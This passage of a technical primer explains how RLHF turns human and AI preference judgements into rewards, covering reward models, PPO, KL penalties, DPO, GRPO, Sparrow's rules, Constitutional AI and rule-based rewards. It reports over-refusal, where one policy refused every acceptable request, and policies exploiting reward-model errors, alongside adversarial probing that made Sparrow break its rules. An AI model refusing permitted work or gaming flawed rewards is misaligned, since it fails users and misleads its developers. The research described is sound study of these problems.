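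The assumption that all raters are equally reliable is more doubtful. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply the gap between two scores by a reliability factor that depends on information about the rater. With the gap of 1.5 from the example, a rater with a factor of 2 would pick the calm reply 95% of the time, and one with a factor of 0.5 would pick it 68% of the time. A rater with a factor of 0 picks at random, and one with a negative factor tends to pick the worse response. The algorithm alternates between improving the scores and improving the reliability estimates. It also produces a confidence interval for the difference between two scores, so a developer can see whether an apparent preference might be noise. The method's guarantees cover only a simplified reward model, in which the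 network's internal features stay fixed and training adjusts only the final weights.

Reliability factors still leave everyone with the same true values. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a single scale implies transitive preferences, meaning that if people prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C. Real majorities can break this rule when raters have different priorities. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that choices fit the formula exactly when each response has a fixed strength and, for every pair, the odds of choosing one over the other equal the ratio of their strengths.

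When raters' choices don't fit the formula, training still produces scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it finds the closest approximation the formula allows, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, and the data contain equal numbers of the three pairs. The closest approximation gives all three responses the same score and so predicts an even split for every pair. The scores don't show that raters had a clear preference in each pair.

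The assumption of independent errors fails when raters who like one response also tend to like similar ones. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) uses a classic example about red and blue buses, which can be adapted to two nearly identical courteous replies and one blunt one. Half the raters prefer courtesy, with no favourite between the two courteous replies, and half prefer bluntness. Every pair then splits evenly, so pairwise comparisons would give all three replies the same score. But if raters choose the best of all three, the blunt reply gets half the votes and each courteous reply gets a quarter. A reward model trained on those votes with the usual extension of the formula would score the blunt reply 0.69 higher than each of the others.

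*RLHF and IIA* (2023) reports such a reversal in an experiment with simulated raters, most of whom preferred GPT-4's responses to GPT-3.5's. A reward model trained on pairs of responses picked the preferred one about 70% of the time. One trained on sets of four tended to give GPT-3.5's responses higher scores, and its predictions were worse than random guessing.

Pairwise comparisons avoid this vote-splitting, but they can't be used to tell that the two courteous replies appeal to the same people. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that, in the model they study, no amount of pairwise data is enough to recover such correlations, but choices of the best of three are. OpenAI's complete rankings contained some of this information, since each recorded one person's view of several responses, but splitting the rankings into pairs discarded it.

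## How does the score change what the language model says?

The reward model only scores text. A separate algorithm uses the scores to adjust, in small steps, the probabilities that the policy, the language model in training, assigns to words. OpenAI's training run for InstructGPT used about 256,000 responses to some 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight per prompt.

### One training step

Each training step begins with an unlabelled prompt. Bai and colleagues took 137,000 prompts from their existing data and had a language model write another 369,000, showing it about ten good human-written examples at a time.

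Suppose the step draws the angry spreadsheet user's message. The policy writes a reply one token at a time, picking each token at random according to its current probabilities, and the reward model scores the finished reply. The policy could produce an enormous number of replies, but it helps to pretend that there are only three:

- it insults the user back 20% of the time, for a score of −1;
- it gives an evasive reply, such as a suggestion to consult the manual, 50% of the time, for a score of 0.5;
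- it calmly fixes the formula 30% of the time, for a score of 2.

The algorithm then compares each reply's score with the score the policy earns on average for this prompt, which is 0.2 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.65. The difference is the reply's advantage, which is +1.35 for the calm reply, −0.15 for the evasive one and −1.65 for the insult. The algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make each token of a reply more probable if the reply's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the adjustment.

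The evasive reply therefore loses a little probability even though its score is above zero. It will lose more later, because the expected score rises as calm replies become common.

The policy can only learn from replies it produces. If a calm, helpful reply had a probability of one in a billion, the policy would almost certainly never produce it during training, so training could not reinforce it. This is one practical reason to train on demonstrations first.

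### The value function

There are too many possible replies to list them all and average their scores, so PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI and Anthropic both used in 2022, estimates the expected score with another network, called the value function. This network takes the prompt and the reply so far and predicts the final score. It is trained to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the actual scores. Stiennon and colleagues started it as a copy of the reward model. They kept its weights separate from the policy's because updates to shared weights could have damaged the policy early in training.

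The value function also helps to work out which words raised or lowered the score. The reward model gives one score for the whole reply, although a reply may contain a correct formula followed by a sneer. Suppose the value function predicts 1.8 after the formula and 0.2 after the first words of the sneer. The drop of 1.6 counts mainly against the sneer. It usually counts against the words shortly before the sneer too, because PPO combines the changes in prediction over the tokens that follow each word. If the value function predicts poorly, PPO may penalize the wrong words.

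### How PPO limits each update

Generating replies takes a lot of computation, so developers want to update the policy several times on the same batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) report in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that doing this with the simple rule above often changes the policy far too much. They therefore limited how much the algorithm can gain from changing any one probability.

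For each token, PPO computes the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the policy generated the batch. It then maximises the average of:

min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) × advantage)

The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. If a token had a probability of 10%, the objective doesn't improve further on this batch when an update raises it past 12% in a good reply or lowers it below 8% in a bad one. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, a change in the wrong direction, such as making a token in a bad reply more probable, still counts against the update in full.

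Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best run scored 1. The average score with the clip was 0.82. With no limit, it was −0.39, mostly because training made the robot much worse than random on one task.

However, the clip resets with every batch. Twenty batches that each raise a probability by 20% would multiply it by about 38, so PPO needs something else to control how far the policy moves over all of training.

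### The penalty for moving away from the start

RLHF usually does this with a KL penalty, which it subtracts from the reward. The full objective is to maximise:

average score − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the average of log(current probability / starting probability) over replies sampled from the current policy, and it is zero when the two policies are the same. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving, so a small β means a weak penalty. In practice, the algorithm subtracts β times each reply's log ratio from that reply's reward. A reply that has become more likely than it was at the start therefore loses reward, and one that has become less likely gains some.

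Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without the penalty, the best possible policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring reply, or share it among any replies tied for first. This would happen even if the reward model captured human preferences perfectly. The penalty preserves some variety and also guards against the strange high-scoring text mentioned earlier.

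A coding mistake by Ziegler and colleagues showed the separate effects of the reward and the penalty in the objective. The mistake reversed the sign of the reward, and they would normally have expected this to produce gibberish. But it also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the policy kept to natural language and produced fluent text that was as bad as possible by the raters' standards.

### Where the training leads

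The objective has an exact solution:

new probability = starting probability × exp(score / β) / Z

Here exp is the exponential function, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The table shows the formula applied to the three replies.

| Reply | Score | Start | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult back | −1 | 20% | 17% | 2% | 0.0004% |
| Evasive | 0.5 | 50% | 49% | 26% | 0.4% |
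| Calm help | 2 | 30% | 34% | 71% | 99.6% |
| Average score | | 0.65 | 0.76 | 1.53 | 1.99 |

Subtracting each reply's penalty from its score, with β = 1, shows why the formula is right. Calm help has gone from 30% to 71%, so its penalty is 0.86, which leaves 1.14. The other two replies have become rarer, so their penalties are negative. Subtracting them adds 0.64 to the evasive reply's score and 2.14 to the insult's, which brings both to 1.14. Because all three values are equal, shifting probability between the replies can't improve the objective. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short general proof. It rewrites the objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence of the trained policy from the formula's policy, and that divergence is smallest when the two policies are identical.

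The formula also connects the penalty to the raters' preferences. The reward gap of 1.5 between calm help and the evasive reply means predicted odds of about 4.5 to 1 that a rater prefers calm help. With β = 1, training multiplies the policy's own odds of giving calm help rather than the evasive reply by the same factor. Those odds start at 30 to 50, or 0.6 to 1, and end at 2.7 to 1. With β = 0.25, training multiplies them by 4.5 four times, and they end at about 240 to 1. Korbak and colleagues describe the process as Bayesian updating, in which the starting policy is the prior belief and the reward is the evidence. In this view, a β of 0.25 counts the same evidence four times.

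A weak penalty helps if the scores are right, but it amplifies mistakes just as much. Suppose the reward model wrongly gave the insult a score of 2.5, perhaps because the insult came with a long and impressive explanation. The insult's share would rise from 20% to 44% with β = 1, and to 83% with β = 0.25. A later section describes how policies behave when developers train them hard on scores with such errors.

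A strong KL penalty leaves some of the bad behaviour in place. With β = 1, the policy still insults one angry user in 42. Reducing that to one in a million without changing β would require a score of about −11 for the insult. A reward model trained on comparisons would give such a score only if it predicted that raters would prefer calm help by odds of nearly half a million to one. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that, once training with a KL penalty has nearly converged, making bad outputs rarer generally means accepting a lower average return. Bai and colleagues used the reward model's score directly as the reward, but they suspected that penalising bad behaviour more heavily might improve a model's worst responses.

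### How strong the penalty is in practice

Developers choose much smaller values of β than those in the table. OpenAI used 0.02 for InstructGPT, while Bai and colleagues used 0.001 and thought the penalty might be "wholly unnecessary". A real reply contains many tokens, and small changes in their probabilities add up, so the KL divergence can become far larger than in the example, where it could never exceed 1.6. Bai and colleagues report that theirs was typically below 100. At a KL divergence of 100, OpenAI's β would take 2 points off the reward, and theirs would take off 0.1.

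Korbak and colleagues argue that RLHF works because it keeps the model close to a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. Bai and colleagues' good results with almost no KL penalty challenge this explanation. But a policy can also stay close to its starting point because training stops early, and the exact solution describes only where training would end if it ran to completion. During training, Bai and colleagues found that the score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the improvement in score required about four times the divergence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet explain this pattern.

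Developers still have to train the model even though the solution is known, because the solution includes Z, a sum over every possible reply to a prompt, and no computer could add them all up. They use reinforcement learning to approach the solution by trial and error, which takes a lot of computation. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days (one graphics processor running for 320 days, or 320 of them for one day) to train a policy with 6.7 billion parameters.

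### Picking the best of several replies

A developer can also use the reward model without changing the language model. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n replies to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Before they had a policy trained by reinforcement learning, Bai and colleagues used this method, mostly with n = 16, to show their crowdworkers better replies.

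With four draws from the starting policy in the example, the user gets calm help unless none of the four replies offers it, so the share of calm help rises from 30% to 76%. The user sees an insult only if all four replies are insults, which happens 0.16% of the time. Calm help is about as common with β = 1, but insults are much more common. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so it chooses any higher-scoring reply over an insult, no matter how small the gap.

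Stiennon and colleagues give the KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model as log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16 this is about 1.8, which is small by the standards of reinforcement learning. Moving much further takes many more samples, because the divergence grows only logarithmically with n. Unlike training, best-of-n also repeats its computation for every question a user asks. Rejection sampling, the subject of a chapter in Lambert's textbook, avoids this by fine-tuning the model on the best-scoring replies.

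### Training on the comparisons directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the exact solution above. Rearranging that formula gives the score that would make a particular policy the best one:

score = β × log(new probability / starting probability) + β × log Z

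The last term still contains the impossible sum. But Z is the same for every reply to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so it cancels. The standard loss for a reward model then becomes a loss for the language model itself:

loss = −log σ(β × log-ratio of chosen reply − β × log-ratio of rejected reply)

The log-ratio is the logarithm of a reply's new probability divided by its starting probability. In the example with β = 1, it is 0.86 for calm help and −0.64 for the evasive reply. The difference, 1.5, equals the gap between their scores. The change in a model's probabilities therefore contains the same information as a reward model's scores. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, use this to compare models from different companies. They treat one model as if reinforcement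 learning had produced it from the other, then calculate the reward that would have led to that change.

Training raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. As in reward model training, the pairs that the model currently gets wrong have the most influence. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL penalty remains implicit, because the loss compares every probability with the starting model's.

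Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO is also much simpler to run. Its main weakness is that it usually learns from a fixed set of replies collected beforehand. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) distinguishes it from methods such as PPO on this basis. If the policy developed a new kind of polite put-down that appeared in none of the comparisons, the reward model used in PPO would at least score it, rightly or wrongly, while DPO would leave it untested.

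### Repeated rounds of comparisons

If training succeeds, the language model writes better replies than the models that supplied the reward model's training data. That data contains few comparisons between replies this good, so developers collect new comparisons.

Bai and colleagues did this roughly every week for about five weeks in 2022. In each round they trained the best policy they could, then had crowdworkers talk to it and choose between its responses. They added these choices to the existing data and trained a new reward model and a new policy instead of continuing with the old ones. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's replies less varied, so they gave the workers several versions of the model at once to keep the data diverse.

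Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models, but these also had about 20% more data and better training settings than the earlier ones, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained one policy on about 44,000 of the original comparisons and another on the same number, drawn equally from the original data, the best-of-n stage and the weekly rounds. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers preferred the second policy, so fresh comparisons improved the policy more than the same number of old ones.

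Workers' choices became harder for the reward model to predict as the replies improved. The final reward model predicted them with 74% accuracy on the original data, 70% on the best-of-n data and 67% on the data from the weekly rounds. All 22,000 weekly comparisons were about helpfulness, and none came from red teaming. The experiment is good evidence that fresh comparisons make a model more helpful, but it didn't test whether they also make it less abusive.

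### Which algorithms developers use now

PPO is demanding because it uses four models at once: the policy, a copy of the starting policy, the reward model and the value function. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption from Contaminated Retrieval* (2026) identifies this demand as PPO's drawback and describes group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) as part of a new mainstream. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same shift from PPO to methods with no value function.

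GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, generates a group of replies to the same prompt and compares each with the others. Suppose a group of four contains one insult, two evasive replies and one calm reply, with an average score of 0.5. GRPO subtracts this average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures the scores' spread. The resulting values, called advantages, are −1.41 for the insult, 0 for both evasive replies and +1.41 for the calm reply. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the rest of the method as similar to PPO, with a clip and a KL penalty.

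When all the replies are bad, comparing them only with one another still reinforces the least bad one. If the policy answers the angry user with four insults, the mildest gets a positive advantage and becomes more probable. A good value function would have predicted a score of 0.65, so all four would have had negative advantages and become less probable. GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the problem worse by turning even tiny differences between the insults into large advantages.

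*Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) lists several newer variants that change other details. GSPO calculates the probability ratio for the whole reply, because ratios for single tokens are noisy, and DAPO sets different limits for raising and lowering probabilities.

According to *WildTrace*, current recipes typically combine training on demonstrations, DPO and reinforcement learning. In the November 2026 version of his book, Lambert treats learning from preferences as the second of three stages, after training on examples and before reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

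It is less clear what the largest companies use for their assistants. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls GRPO the dominant choice for reasoning models and PPO the main method behind GPT-4 and Claude. The claim about PPO fits what OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2022, but it isn't good evidence about the models they released in 2026.

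## How do written guidelines get into the reward?

When a guideline reaches the reward only through raters' choices, parts of it can get lost, and raters also add preferences that nobody asked for. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which raters ranked replies to requests about self-harm. Some favoured replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Fixing a habit like this often means collecting the data again. Since 2022, developers have looked for more direct ways to turn the text of a guideline into a reward.

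### Sparrow's 23 rules

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answers factual questions and can search Google for evidence. They wrote 23 short rules for it, each of which a rater could understand without reading the others. Several rules address abuse and bias by forbidding threats, insults, stereotypes and microaggressions (statements that subtly communicate a bias against a historically marginalised group). Others forbid giving medical advice or pretending to have a body. Because the original model rarely produced harmful language unless a user provoked it, the researchers could not simply list its failures, so they took most of the harm rules from published classifications of abusive language. A legal expert helped word the rules about professional advice.

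Raters picked the best of several replies, as in other projects. They also did adversarial probing, in which each rater saw a single rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then judged whether it had. DeepMind collected 14,576 probing conversations.

Raters who tried to make the model break one particular rule got it to break that rule more often than raters who looked for harm in general, even though the second group's instructions listed all the harm rules. The gap was especially clear for financial advice, which few people seem to think of as a harm. Developers can therefore direct raters to the rules that have too little data.

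The judgements from probing are used to train a rule model. Its input is a conversation and the text of one rule, followed by the question of whether Sparrow followed that rule. The probability it assigns to the answer "Yes" is the rule's score. Because the rule is part of the input, one network can handle all 23 rules. A separate reward model is trained on the raters' choices between replies.

Reinforcement learning then uses both:

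reward = preference score + average rule score − penalties for length and bad formatting

Rule scores lie between 0 and 1, while preference scores have no fixed range, so if they were simply added, the one that varied more would dominate. Glaese and colleagues therefore normalised each score first, subtracting its running average and dividing by its standard deviation. Because the scores are still added, a high enough preference score can make up for a broken rule.

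The same is true when Sparrow picks the best of eight candidate replies, although the formula there multiplies the scores. It converts the preference score into a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average reply, and multiplies this by the geometric mean of the rule scores. Suppose a neutral fix for the angry spreadsheet user is of average quality and scores 0.99 on all 23 rules, for a total of 0.5 × 0.99, or about 0.50. A sneering fix scores 0.99 on 22 rules and 0.01 on the rule against insults, which gives a geometric mean of 0.81. The sneering fix still wins if its converted preference score is above 0.61, which happens if raters prefer it to the neutral one by odds of about 1.6 to 1. An insult that also broke the rule against harassment would need a higher preference score to win. But because the formula averages across all 23 rules, a single violation can lower the total surprisingly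 little, even when the rule model is almost certain of it.

### What the rules changed

To find out what each part contributed, Glaese and colleagues trained versions of the model with some parts missing. Training on preference alone made people like the replies much more, but the model also broke rules more often when people probed it. This is the usual conflict between being helpful and being harmless, since a model that always engages with the user is easier to lead into breaking rules.

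Adding the rule scores to the reward lowered the violation rate. Adding hostile conversations to the training prompts also lowered it. Some of these came from human raters and others from a language model told to write provocative questions. Making both changes gave the lowest rate, and people still clearly preferred the resulting model to the original. The changes probably work well together because polite questions rarely lead to violations that a rule score could penalise.

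When raters tried to make the finished Sparrow break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations, which covered 18 of the rules. The original model broke the targeted rule roughly three times as often, according to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022). These figures depend on how hard the raters tried and on their own judgments of whether they had succeeded.

Specific rules also made judgements more consistent. The researchers had two other raters for each rule judge 1,078 conversations again. Agreement on whether a conversation broke any of the specific harm rules was 0.53 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.37 for a general rule against harmful statements. An alpha of 0.53 still leaves plenty of disagreement, and agreement was lower on the subtler rules, such as the one on microaggressions.

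A rule model also detected violations better than a classifier that learned only whether a conversation was safe or unsafe. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen bad conversation as worse than a randomly chosen good one. The rule model scored 0.85 and the general classifier 0.77. With half the training data, the scores were 0.81 and 0.69. However, the comparison used only 538 conversations for training and testing combined. Some of the advantage may also come from how the models produced their answers. The rule model answered a question in words, so it could use what the language model had already learned about threats or stereotypes, while the general classifier had to train a new output layer.

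The general rule was still useful. In at least 19 of the 566 conversations where raters probed it, they found harms that no specific rule covered, all involving dangerous information or misinformation.

Training did not reduce violations of five rules: those on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Three of the five are about abuse and bias. Glaese and colleagues suggest three reasons:

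- Sparrow often found web pages that supported a bad answer, including stereotyped opinions, because the researchers had not blocked forums.
- They had collected less data on these rules to protect raters from distressing material.
- Many of the raters who chose between replies had never worked with the rules, so they may have picked replies that broke them without realising it.

The rules on stereotypes, insults and microaggressions did have much less data, with between 515 and 562 ratings each, compared with 4,302 for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions. But the shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, because the rule against sexual aggression had only 284 ratings and isn't among the five. If the third reason is right, the preference score rewarded some replies that the rule score penalised. Rules about single replies also don't address patterns across many replies,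 and Sparrow's scores on some tests of social bias got worse, as a later section explains.

### Constitutional AI: a language model applies the principles

Sparrow still needed people to judge whether responses broke each rule. In December 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* replaced human judgements of harm with those of a language model. The model applies 16 short principles, which the researchers call a constitution.

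The method has two stages. In the first, an assistant trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a bad response. It then criticises its answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. In one example, the assistant recommends an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, criticises this as an invasion of the neighbour's privacy, and rewrites the answer to advise against it. The researchers repeated this process four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, then trained a base model on the rewritten answers. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the rewritten answers were still generally less harmful.

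The second stage produces the reward. The model from the first stage writes two responses to each prompt, and another language model estimates the probability that one is better according to a given principle. One such principle favours whatever "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. The researchers trained a single reward model on 182,831 of these AI judgements about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Training then continued as in ordinary RLHF.

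A probability contains more information than a rater's click. If the judging model gives one response a 90% chance of being better, training aims for a gap of about 2.2 between the reward model's scores for the two responses. At 60%, the target gap is only about 0.4, so the rewards differ little when the judging model is unsure. Training on these probabilities worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1.

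The researchers also had the judging model reason in writing before it answered. This made larger models better at picking the right response on a set of 438 test questions, but it also made them overconfident, with probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Policies trained on those judgements gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore limited every probability to between 40% and 60%, so the best-fitting gap between two responses' reward scores is at most about 0.4 for any one judgement.

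Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm, but the comparison wasn't quite even. For the test, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer responses that explained an objection over ones that dodged the question. The human judgements used in training were collected earlier, without that instruction, and had probably rewarded dodging. The result therefore partly reflects a better guideline as well as a better judge. It also shows why the method is appealing, since the researchers could change the principles by editing a few sentences, whereas changing the human data would have meant collecting new comparisons.

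During the project, policies trained for too long became harsh, or told almost every hostile user that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, and the responses seemed to improve.

### Rule-based rewards: a guideline as yes-or-no questions

A principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the definition of harm to the language model. To get tighter control, Mu and colleagues started with a detailed policy that sorts requests into categories and assigns each category one of three responses: a brief refusal, a gentler refusal for people at risk of self-harm, or full compliance. For example, a request for hateful content should get a brief refusal, while a request for help classifying hateful text should get full compliance.

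They then broke the policy down into propositions, which are simple true-or-false statements about a response, such as "it contains an apology," "it refuses," or "it uses judgmental language about the user." A language model grades the response by estimating the probability that each proposition is true. Language models answer narrow questions like these more accurately than they apply a long policy all at once.

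The total reward adds the results to the score of an ordinary reward model:

total reward = reward model's score + w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …

Each p is the probability of a proposition, or of a whole class of response such as "ideal", and each w is a weight that can be positive or negative. To set the weights, the researchers had a language model write good, mediocre and unacceptable responses to about 6,700 prompts. The policy determines how these should rank. For each pair, the loss is:

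loss = max(0, 1 + reward of worse response − reward of better response)

The loss reaches zero once the better response scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. Suppose the reward model gives the sneering spreadsheet fix 2.0 and the neutral fix 1.8, and the grader's probabilities for judgmental language are 0.90 and 0.05. A weight of about −1.41 on that proposition changes the totals to 0.73 and 1.73, which gives the neutral fix the required 1-point lead. There are only about 20 weights for each type of response, so a laptop can fit them in a few minutes.

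People labelled 518 responses for this method, and the researchers used the labels to improve the grader's instructions. The method doesn't require a reward model to learn the rules from examples, which avoids a problem the researchers had with human data. For comparison, they had experienced raters score responses to the same prompts and trained a reward model on the scores. The first policy trained this way refused every acceptable request in their evaluation. Too few examples ranked a refusal low, so the reward model learned that refusing was nearly as good as helping. The raters had followed their instructions, but nobody had told them how many bad refusals to include.

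After correcting that data, the researchers compared three policies on 353 prompts and judged the responses themselves, without knowing which policy had written them.

| Training | Responses free of disallowed content | Acceptable requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained with rule-based rewards had the best balance of safety and usefulness, but it wasn't the safest. On 790 unsafe prompts from real chatbot conversations, 96.0% of its responses were free of disallowed content, compared with 99.8% for the model trained on human safety data. The next section discusses the drawbacks of unnecessary refusals.

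The method also needs a capable grader. Average accuracy on the propositions rose from 44% for the smallest model tested to 94% for the largest, which was comparable in size to GPT-4. Policies trained with weaker graders refused too many acceptable requests.

### Rubrics and reasoning before the verdict

OpenAI's propositions apply to whole categories of requests, whereas a rubric is often written for one prompt. A rubric is a list of criteria, each with a number of points. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the points for those criteria become the reward. Rubrics are a common form of the grading against written criteria that *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* describes.

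A rubric for responses to the spreadsheet user might give five points for a working formula, two for explaining the error and three for a civil tone. The neutral fix would earn all ten points, the sneering fix seven, and the long apology with a broken formula perhaps three. If seven seems too high for an insulting response, the developer can make civility a requirement and give zero to any response that fails it. A rubric lets the developer set this trade-off explicitly, but it covers civility only if someone thinks to include it.

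A reasoning reward model writes an analysis before it gives a verdict or a score, much like the judging model in *Constitutional AI* when it reasoned first. It can, for example, work through a formula step by step, while an ordinary reward model has to produce its score in a single pass. Developers can also read the analysis when a verdict looks wrong.

Generating the extra text takes a lot of compute. At 500 tokens of analysis per response, grading a batch of 8,192 responses (the size NVIDIA gave for Nemotron 3 Ultra) would require generating about four million tokens, whereas an ordinary reward model generates none.

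Human comparisons can still be used to train a reasoning reward model, for example by rewarding it whenever its verdict matches a person's recorded choice. But a random guess between two responses would match half the time, so a match is weak evidence that the model's analysis was sound.

### How much human judgement remains in 2026

Anthropic has published more than most companies about how it uses written guidelines. Its first constitution for its Claude models appeared in May 2023 and drew principles from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Lambert stresses in his course slides that this constitution was an input to training, which sampled principles from it, and not a description of how the finished model would behave. Anthropic reported in *Claude's Constitution*, its post about that version, that the model had received no human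 data on harmlessness.

In 2024, Anthropic used a similar method to train broader traits. *Claude's Character* includes the example of a willingness to disagree with views that the model considers unethical or mistaken. Claude generated all the data, but Anthropic said that researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2024).

The constitution of January 2026 replaces the list of principles with long explanations of how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses it to write training conversations and responses, and to rank possible responses, all of which can help train later models. The rankings serve the same purpose as raters' comparisons in ordinary RLHF.

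In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) explain why they prefer explanations to rules. They argue that rules fail in situations nobody foresaw, and that training on a narrow rule can have wide effects. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. The authors accept that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to manipulate, and they keep a few absolute prohibitions for the most dangerous cases.

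This is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's approach in 2024, which made rules as specific as possible so that a grader could check them. A grader can easily check a proposition such as "the response contains an apology", but the proposition can't cover an unfamiliar situation. An explanation might cover it, though it leaves the grader more to interpret.

Written guidelines can also affect a model without a reward. In May 2026, Anthropic described experiments that trained a base model on documents written by language models, including fictional stories and discussions of who Claude is. This training uses ordinary next-token prediction, so it doesn't require scoring responses.

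Anthropic didn't say in its January 2026 announcement how much human comparison data remains in Claude's training. The claim about the first constitution covered only harmlessness, and the method published in 2022 used human comparisons for helpfulness, so we can't conclude that Claude's training no longer uses them. Human comparisons are clearly still used to train open models such as Nemotron-Cascade 2, but their share of the training data for the best-known assistants isn't public.

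### Cost, revision and what rules leave out

The approaches differ most in how much human work they need and in what happens when a developer changes a guideline. With every approach, the policy needs more training before its behaviour changes.

| Approach | Human judgements about harm | Work needed to change a guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings (InstructGPT) | part of the rankings for about 33,000 prompts | instruct raters again, collect new rankings, retrain the reward model |
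| Rule model (Sparrow) | 14,576 probing conversations | collect ratings for the new rule, retrain the rule model |
| Constitutional AI | none | edit the principles, generate new AI judgements, retrain the reward model |
| Rule-based rewards | 518 labelled responses | edit the propositions and the grader's instructions, refit the weights |

The last two approaches take more work than the numbers show. Mu and colleagues needed several rounds of checking and rewriting to get accurate answers from their grader, and they assume that a company has already agreed on a detailed policy. Raters need similar attention, with weekly reviews of their work and clearer instructions whenever a gap appears. A correction to the grader applies to all the data immediately, while a correction to raters' instructions may make earlier data useless. A small amount of human data is also a poor substitute for the grader.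 When the researchers cut their human safety data to 518 responses, the model scored 81.5 on a combined measure of safety and willingness to help, against 94.1 with rule-based rewards. The two datasets had different raters, so the comparison is rough.

Sparrow scores each rule separately. Glaese and colleagues note that this lets developers change the weight of each rule after collecting the data, which a single overall ranking doesn't allow.

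A ranking can reflect qualities that nobody has put into words. Mu and colleagues expect rules to be harder to apply to qualities like how good an essay is, because a rule can forbid slang but can't easily define coherence. They therefore added their rules to a reward model trained on human comparisons instead of replacing it. When they removed that model's score for safety-related prompts, the policy refused acceptable requests slightly more often.

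Their results also suggest that comparisons can teach a model to behave more safely without a written rule. Reinforcement learning on helpfulness comparisons alone made the model safer than it had been after training on demonstrations, even though the data included no unsafe requests. The researchers guess that raters generally preferred polite responses, and that politeness goes along with safety. Training Sparrow on preferences alone had the opposite effect, perhaps because hostile raters were testing it against rules that the people choosing between replies had never seen. Whether unwritten preferences help therefore seems to depend on which rules a developer cares about and how closely raters' tastes match them.

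## Does this training make models less abusive, and at what cost?

How much RLHF reduces abuse depends on what the comparisons reward. In 2022, for example, OpenAI mostly rewarded InstructGPT for doing what users asked, while Anthropic also trained its assistant on attempts to provoke it.

### InstructGPT was less toxic only on request

Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentence openings, some of them offensive. The models continued each sentence, and an automatic classifier called Perspective estimated how toxic the continuations were. Raters also checked continuations of 1,729 openings for "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable text".

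When the prompt included an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. When both models were instructed to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic output than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

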